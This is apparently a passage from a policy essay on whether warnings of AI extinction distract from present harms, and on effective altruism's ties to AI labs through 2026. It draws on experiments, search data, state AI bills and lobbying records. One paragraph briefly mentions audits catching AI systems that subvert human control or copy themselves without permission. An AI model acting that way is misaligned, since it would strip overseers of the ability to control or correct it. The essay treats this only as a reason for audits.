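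The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

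Each participant in the three main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject matter would differ between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

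The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, since some will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
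|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
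| Impact of immediate harms | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, but only one of those increases is statistically reliable. Participants in the third study thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were much more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

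The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which is what a distraction effect would look like. It narrowly misses significance after adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures for the third study imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 would be surprising there. The results may differ because participants in the second study rated a single statement about each type of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them, or because half the second sample was British. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed, which is more cautious than their title.

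The experiments are good evidence that readers who worry about extinction do not stop worrying about bias as a result, but they are much weaker evidence about newspapers or parliaments. A participant can rate every danger highly, whereas a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot use that time for other issues. The researchers also chose what everyone read, which removed the stage where displacement seems most likely, when an editor chooses one story over another. And the experiments tested a single sitting, while the critics are describing years of coverage. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

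Whittaker's version of the claim was about regulation from the start. In June 2023 she complained that people were using a ghost story to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulators ought to solve. Talk of speculative risks could change policymakers' priorities without changing those of ordinary readers.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In an earlier attempt, in late 2023, Erich Grunewald looked at what people and institutions did after that spring's warnings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the camp worried about extinction than to its critics. He collected data on Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, foundation grants and new policy, and admitted that each was weak evidence on its own.

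For the searches, he used data from January 2022 onwards and a simple statistical model. He assumed that interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depends on interest in extinction risk, interest in AI generally and other influences unrelated to either. He then estimated how searches for 14 critics, organisations and present harms changed when searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4. The other ten estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

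Whittaker was among the ten, but people searched for her name more after the warnings than before. Her Twitter following also jumped around that time, as did Bender's. The warnings may have helped their best-known opponents, since journalists who report a frightening claim usually look for someone to dispute it.

There was no sign of displacement in the grants either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it promised $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. Grunewald did find some evidence for the critics in the British prime minister's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related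 to extinction. The organisers said, perhaps reasonably, that existing international processes and national governments could handle the other harms better.

None of these counts can be compared with a 2023 in which nobody talked about extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searches about biased algorithms rose from 100 to 150 that year but would have risen to 180 without that talk. The talk would then have reduced searches by 30, even though they rose overall. ChatGPT was also drawing people to every AI topic, and Grunewald's model can separate that from the effect of the warnings only if its assumptions hold, which he doubted. Grants also take time to arrange, so money promised in August 2023 may reflect decisions that a foundation had made much earlier.

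### What later evidence adds

No later count seems to have settled the matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, still called the distraction claim contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. That is the closest thing to a finding of displacement, and it rightly focuses on institutions instead of individual readers. But it is an argument about how agendas work, and no one has yet measured how much attention those harms lost. The review concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

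Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI has fallen and risen again. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said that people had stopped discussing the fears of 2023. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

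If talk of extinction crowds out coverage of present harms, coverage of biased or abusive systems should have recovered during the lull and fallen again after Coxon's post. Someone could test this with newspaper archives and parliamentary committee agendas, using news on unrelated subjects as a comparison. The view counts alone cannot show it because they only measure attention to extinction.

Two sources suggest that warnings of AI catastrophe have less power over institutions and voters than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. People became more concerned when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of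 Lords explicitly warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. The Lords still thought catastrophic risks were impossible to rule out, though less likely than the nearer ones, and noted that nobody had early-warning indicators for them.

Defenders of effective altruism add that the amount of attention given to AI is not fixed. An editor who sees that readers want stories about dangerous AI may also commission more stories about biased AI, at the expense of an unrelated subject. The Zurich and search data fit this explanation better than they fit simple displacement. The argument is less convincing for a legislature, where a bill must compete for the time of the few members who understand the subject.

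### Who gains from a warning, and whether it is true

Even if AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence, that is not evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Smoke alarm makers profit when people fear fires, and fires are still a real danger. Critics who conclude that superintelligence isn't dangerous because companies benefit from talking about it are making a logical mistake.

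The more careful critics say that interests affect which warnings get heard. *AI and the falling sky*, a paper on existential risk and medical ethics, points to the conflicts of interest that arise when technology leaders direct the public debate on ethics. The Wire Science suggests that these leaders might prefer to draw attention to a hypothetical threat because it requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms AI already causes. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made a similar suggestion to Heaven in 2023, saying that talk of extinction might let companies agree with regulators that AI is dangerous without giving up any current business.

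Motive also matters more for some kinds of evidence than others. When a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, listeners must rely largely on that person's judgement and honesty, so it is reasonable to ask what the person gains. An experiment that others can repeat depends much less on who ran it. The British cyber tests are stronger in this respect than any signed statement because a government institute carried them out.

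The same suspicion applies to people who play the danger down. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist for AI, called the doomsayers "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the debate an absurd use of time. That November Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges, which is nearly the same as Whittaker's distraction argument. Their companies had strong reasons to avoid strict rules on advanced models. Coxon, by contrast, gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups to issue his warning. The interests involved are too mixed to settle the question, and the critics have a stronger case when they ask for equal attention to warnings from people without a company or a fortune behind them.

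### People harmed now and people in the future

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts about attention. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, takes its title from the principle that even a small probability of vast damage justifies serious attention, which most people accept in aviation and nuclear power.

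The difficult part is estimating how small the risk is. If the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 10 percent, the expected toll is 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, including warehouse workers and welfare claimants whom Whittaker wants to protect. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and other causes of death deserve more effort unless one also counts people who have not been born. For this reason, Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction was mostly unproductive. People who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to dispute about priorities.

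That seems too optimistic, because many critics reject the method as well as the numbers. They think that if a biased system wrongly denies someone benefits, that person has a claim against the people who built and used it, and that a chance of preventing a larger harm later does not cancel the claim. The article on the UN compact criticizes wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", particularly in the global South. A longtermist can answer that future people also have claims but cannot voice them because they do not yet exist. Neither position follows from evidence about AI. One can think, as many people do, that duties to repair harm come first, and still want to spend something on preventing a catastrophe.

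Both camps ask for audits, which could serve both aims. An article in TIME argues that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves without permission. An auditor with limited time would still have to choose which of these problems to test for first.

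## What the record of laws and lobbying shows about common interests

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models hire outside auditors every year. Groups linked to effective altruism campaigned for it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta campaigned against it. This split counts against the claim by some critics that the movement and the labs have a common interest, though how much depends on what those critics mean by "common interest".

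The charge of regulatory capture depends on the movement and the labs wanting the same laws. Both say that AI will soon be immensely powerful, and they share people and money, as the board seats, job moves and Anthropic shares show, but they could still want different laws. The evidence on which laws they want is unusually good, because companies and campaign groups tend to take sides on bills in public.

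### Licensing and voluntary commitments in 2023

The critics' case is strongest for 2023. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement on extinction. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a repost of a Politico report from late that year, effective altruists in Washington were also pushing for licences, along with reporting rules and restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

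Licensing can help the larger companies it regulates, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in testing, security and legal fees. That would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $10 million one. Restrictions on open-source models would also remove a free alternative to the labs' products. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". People who believe that could protect the labs from competition without intending to help them.

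But Congress never created the licence. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release and share information about risks. The commitments carried no penalties of their own. A month earlier, TIME had reported that OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. The labs benefited in 2023 mostly by avoiding binding rules, which fits Whittaker's complaint about distraction better than the fear that licences would shut out rivals.

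Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that very few of the groups lobbying him asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias. Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called it a mistake to see the organization's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, said that Washington should work on near-term and existential risks together, but he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which somewhat supports Lieu's account.

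### "Mind the Gap" and military AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. One purpose was to spot models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Politico reported that RAND, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, played a crucial role in drafting the order.

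A year later, Whittaker co-wrote her most technical criticism of this approach, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024). *Mind the Gap* argues that the focus on such weapons had hidden how armed forces were already using AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. Almost no existing model passed the threshold, so the order's reporting rules did not cover current military uses. A small model built for one military task might never reach it, and developers can match a large model's abilities with less computing power. The other popular proposal was to stop developers publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that attackers can recover training data, or build a copy of the model, just by sending it questions and studying the answers.

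They worry most about personal data, because an army can use the information in commercial models to decide whom to watch or kill. As a precedent, they cite Israel's use in Gaza of the AI systems Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, they write, facilitated a significant civilian death toll. Those systems were not general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, but by 2024 companies were offering general-purpose models for similar work, and Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool.

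Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to address personal data in training sets and to consider keeping commercial models out of military systems altogether. They also want armed forces to be able to trace every part of a system to its origin. After the school strike in Iran, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data used or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, Oslobođenje reports. This response suggests why traceability matters, since somebody else has to be able to check the data if the supplier takes no responsibility for it.

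The paper shows that the order had a gap more convincingly than it explains why. Governments often exempt their own armed forces, whether or not effective altruists advise them, and Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether the omission was deliberate. In the month they published, the Biden administration issued separate rules on AI in national security, which banned some uses outright. Their description of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction as "hypothetical" also now seems less apt. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Still, the labs did find business in the area the order left out. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all agreed to make their models available for American defence work.

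### Who wanted SB 1047

California's bill, SB 1047, is a good test because it dealt with catastrophic risks and would have been enforceable. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test whether the models could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or help with a biological weapon, and keep a means of shutting them down. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists among the sponsors the youth group Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that published the extinction statement.

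Meta told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google made a similar complaint, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI wanted California to leave the subject to the federal government. Wiener replied in Fortune (2024) that Congress had failed to act on data privacy and social media and would probably fail again. In mid-August, The Nation (2024) found no major AI company that supported the bill. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, then backed it, and Anthropic, which had won several amendments, called it good on balance.

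Supporters of the bill welcomed this. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the movement, recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that many opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for regulatory capture, and said that three of the biggest AI companies had proved them "exactly wrong" by opposing it. They have a point, since a company has little reason to fight a law that would give it a monopoly. But a lab can oppose a strict state bill and still hope for friendlier federal rules, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* whether OpenAI would have supported the same duties in a federal law.

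The $100 million threshold seems to address the concern about small companies, but the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued to KQED that the threat of lawsuits would harm them indirectly by discouraging large companies from sharing open-source software with them. That is a reasonable worry for a start-up that builds on a model Meta paid to train. But it would be an unusual form of regulatory capture, since Meta was among the bill's fiercest opponents.

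Anthropic's role supports the critics' case more. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says Anthropic requested the most significant amendment, which stopped the state's attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before critical harm had happened or was imminent. Legislators also dropped plans for a new state agency to enforce the law. In Tech Policy Press, a group that campaigns for openness about training data complained that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to effective altruism, had weakened the movement's own bill and then gave it only qualified support.

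Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to applying strict standards to even basic functions when a large system performed them, and that he asked for a law about AI that operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Whittaker's allies want a similar law. Newsom had also just signed 17 other AI bills, including curbs on election deepfakes, so the argument over catastrophic risk had not stopped California from legislating on present harms.

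The campaign for the bill brought together people who usually take opposite sides in this debate. Accountable Tech, a critic of large technology companies, sponsored a petition that more than 7,000 people signed, and an Effective Altruism Forum post, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, counted those signatures as part of the shared effort. Accountable Tech (2024) called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Aguirre (2024), who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit close to the movement, said the companies believed they should "be accountable to no one". Both statements resemble Whittaker's own criticism of the industry. Neither she nor AI Now seems to have taken a public position on the bill, which contained the kind of outside checks she favours but was based on dangers she mostly dismisses.

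### State laws since 2025 and attempts to override them

Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers (November 2026), and most of California's requirements start at the same figure. Most start-ups will never have to comply, so compliance costs can hardly shut them out.

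Meanwhile, the federal government tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders failed to revive it in a defence bill that autumn, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

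| Measure | EA-linked groups | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | AI Now or Whittaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sponsored it | Opposed | Won amendments, then called it good on balance | Both opposed | No known position |
| SB 53 | Backed it | Pressed for federal rules instead | Endorsed | Neither endorsed it | No known position |
| RAISE Act | Backed it | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Neither endorsed it | No known position |
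| Federal override | Opposed | In favour | Opposed the ten-year ban | Both in favour | AI Now opposed |

AI Now and the EA-linked groups both opposed the federal override of state AI laws, which put them at odds with most of the labs. Amba Kak of AI Now testified to Congress against the ten-year ban on those laws in May 2025, and Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times* two weeks later. Their shared opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the EA movement lobbies for what the industry wants, although it is easier to agree on blocking a proposal than on passing a law.

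The bitter fight over SB 53 showed the same thing. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was by then at Encode. In October 2025 he said that while he was working on the new bill, a sheriff's deputy had brought him a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics.

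Anthropic's response to New York's RAISE Act also shows its distance from the movement. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill could endanger smaller companies by imposing multi-million-dollar fines for technical breaches. Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the bill, replied that it covered only developers spending enormous sums. Governor Kathy Hochul later cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

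SB 53 also drew support from outside AI safety. The chief executive of the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, said that SB 53 "safeguards the public", in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does much about biased hiring programs or workplace surveillance. Whittaker's allies can fairly say that the movement spent its political effort on laws that do little about those harms, even though the labs resisted the same laws.

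### Rival political committees

The labs have since taken their disagreements into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside $65 million for its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports AI regulation. By these figures, the committees hostile to strict regulation had more than nine times what Anthropic gave the other side, though Public First Action had other donors.

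Leading the Future made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress, while a committee linked to Public First ran advertisements supporting him. Money from OpenAI's president and from Anthropic therefore funded opposing sides in the same primary, so anyone who claims that the movement serves "the labs" needs to specify which lab.

The most plausible remaining version of the capture argument seems to be the one about Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Whittaker's allies could have made the same charge. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law that required one added little work for it and might have forced rivals to catch up. But OpenAI and Google also published frameworks before SB 53, so Anthropic can't have gained a large advantage over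 them.

### Attacks from the Trump administration

Trump's officials now attack effective altruism for producing too much regulation. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the ideology "dangerous", as Forlini reports. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His complaint stems from a dispute that February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. "Mind the Gap" said policymakers were ignoring uses of this kind, and it was the lab closest to effective altruism that tried to limit them by contract, although it was willing to supply the military in other ways.

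Forlini attributes the campaign to fears of losing ground to China and of AI stocks falling. The campaign does not seem to be working, since a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Whittaker makes the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction prevents the regulation people need. In both accounts, a small movement has great power over policy. Both could be right if the laws the movement backed burdened companies heavily and did nothing for people whom AI harms today. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little for those people, but they also burden companies only lightly.

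Lab leaders have gone back to issuing warnings, with Altman and Amodei both doing so loudly in September 2026. Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown. Timnit Gebru (Whittaker had accused Hinton of ignoring her firing by Google) saw the warnings as "a ploy for regulatory capture" by companies that should be held liable under existing laws, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. After SB 1047, it is sensible to be suspicious of a lab that asks for regulation in general. Its response to a particular bill is better evidence of whether it wants to be regulated.

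### The break with Anthropic, and the case for staying close

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Open Philanthropy had previously helped fund the centre. The Next Web (November 2026) reported that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the fact that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from accelerationists as well as safety researchers.

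The following day, Williams (2026) argued in the AI Frontiers magazine article *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had lost its distance from the labs and was too willing to let machines take charge of the future. He wants humanists to lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Whittaker's side could also make Williams's complaint about closeness to the industry. But Williams and Hendrycks fear superintelligence itself, and they object to the movement because they think it will fail to prevent superintelligence.

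Émile Torres, an allied critic of longtermism, does not separate the movement from the company in this way. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" whose IPO would send billions of dollars to the movement. The movement may well receive that money, but as a description of policy, the label does not fit a year in which a group that EA money helped to build told investors and the public that Anthropic was unsafe. Whittaker does not appear to have commented on the statement or on Williams's article, and her BBC interview came out a month earlier.

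Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known defence of working inside or beside a lab in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. He argued that a careful company at the frontier could pay for safety research on the most powerful models, train people who understand them, and gain a say in how governments regulate AI. He also thought it matters who has the most powerful systems first, because a careful lab might use them to study the dangers of the next ones. He reminded listeners that his wife was Anthropic's president and said his view was "not a ringing endorsement". He warned that a lab that cared mainly about winning would leave everyone less time to work out what was going on.

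Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year ban are good evidence for the influence Karnofsky hoped for, because no other leading lab did both. The weakening of SB 1047 is evidence that a lab also uses such influence for its own benefit. Karnofsky said that everything depends on how a company balances safety against success, and that outsiders would find this very hard to judge. The organisers of the November statement judged it partly by Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped nine months before it went public.
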